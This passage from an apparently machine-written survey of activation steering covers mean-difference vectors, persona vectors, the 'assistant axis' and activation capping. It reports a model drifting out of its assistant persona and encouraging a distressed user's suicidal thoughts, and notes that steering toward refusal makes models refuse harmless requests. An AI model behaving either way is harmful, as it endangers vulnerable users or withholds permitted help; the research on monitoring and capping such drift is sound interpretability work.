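The mean difference detects concepts as well as the linear probe does, and steers the model more than twice as well. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that a classifier's weights can point away from the direction in which a concept changes the activations.

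Prompting did far better than either. The task suits prompting because many of the concepts were specific subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which a model can easily mention on request. The results are weaker evidence about properties that are hard to describe or that prompting often fails to produce.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used supervised data to select and label the features, the features performed nearly as well as LoRA, so the automatic labels had contributed to the weaker earlier results. But LoRA performed well below prompting in Wu and colleagues' results, so this finding doesn't weaken the case for trying a prompt first.

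Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, instead make the features readable by design. They rebuild a layer's activations from about 100 named concepts, such as "politics", so that an operator can turn one down. In a small text model, accuracy on three classification tasks stayed within 0.4 points of the original, but the later layers needed brief retraining to compensate for the lost information.

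### Averages for traits and roles

A persona vector is a mean difference in activations that represents a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that starts from a plain-language description of a trait, generates answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtracts the mean activation of the second group from that of the first. Adding the vector with a negative strength suppresses the trait, which can help if fine-tuning has introduced it by accident. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector without changing them.

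In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed such averages for whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role. They averaged the middle-layer activations over the remaining answers to get a prototype for each role.

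These prototypes differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual character, the helpful assistant. On this dimension, the assistant was 3% of the range from the nearer end. On the next nine dimensions, it was between 27% and 50% from the nearer end. The assistant axis is the assistant's mean activation minus the average of the role prototypes.

Steering slightly away from the assistant made the models more willing to take on a role completely and to stop identifying as an AI. Steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style whatever the role. This may be because averaging hundreds of roles cancels most of what distinguishes them, so the axis points away from the assistant but not towards any particular role.

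### Pushing an activation too far

In *AxBench*, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method, and at earlier layers it eventually weakened the concept too. Steering towards refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so Chrabąszcz and colleagues used MLPM to decide when to steer.

This happens partly because a large push moves the activation to a place where no real input lies. At a strength of 3, a typical polite reply in the first example would move from (4, 3) to (13, 6), a value unlike any the later layers received in training. Bigelow and colleagues found that at large strengths the log odds stopped rising steadily and the models' yes-or-no answers approached an even split, even after many examples of the trait. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened beyond a strength of about 3 for narcissism and two similar traits, and beyond about 1.5 for two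 kinds of nihilism. A researcher could watch for this by measuring the Mahalanobis distance from steered activations to ordinary ones.

Another remedy is to act only when an activation leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues call this activation capping. If v is the assistant axis scaled to length one and τ is the lower limit, an activation with f · v below τ becomes

f + (τ − f · v) v,

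and all others stay the same. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (0.5, 1) moves to (2, 1), but (3, 1) doesn't move. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues report that capping makes harmful or bizarre answers less common without reducing the models' abilities. The limit protects only against changes along this axis, and harmful answers that the model gives in its usual character could stay within the range.

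### From influence to use

Successful steering is evidence that moving the activations along the vector influences the later layers. But the vector may mix two properties, like the earlier CAV for "beard" that leaned towards "necktie". If the polite replies in the examples are also longer, steering may make the answers longer, and a judge may rate them as more polite because of their length.

A model may also respond to a push along a direction that it doesn't rely on in normal use. Removing the component along that direction, as in amnesic probing, tests whether the model relies on it, but the general damage in Pythia shows that removal can also mislead. Using both tests, and comparing each with an equally large change in a random direction, gives stronger evidence than either test alone.

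A method that uses several prototypes needs a further test, because the full set can improve a model even if the individual clusters are meaningless. If the clusters in PDS represent different reasoning strategies, steering the model with each prototype in turn on the same problem should produce different kinds of solution. If every prototype produces the same solution, one vector would probably be enough.
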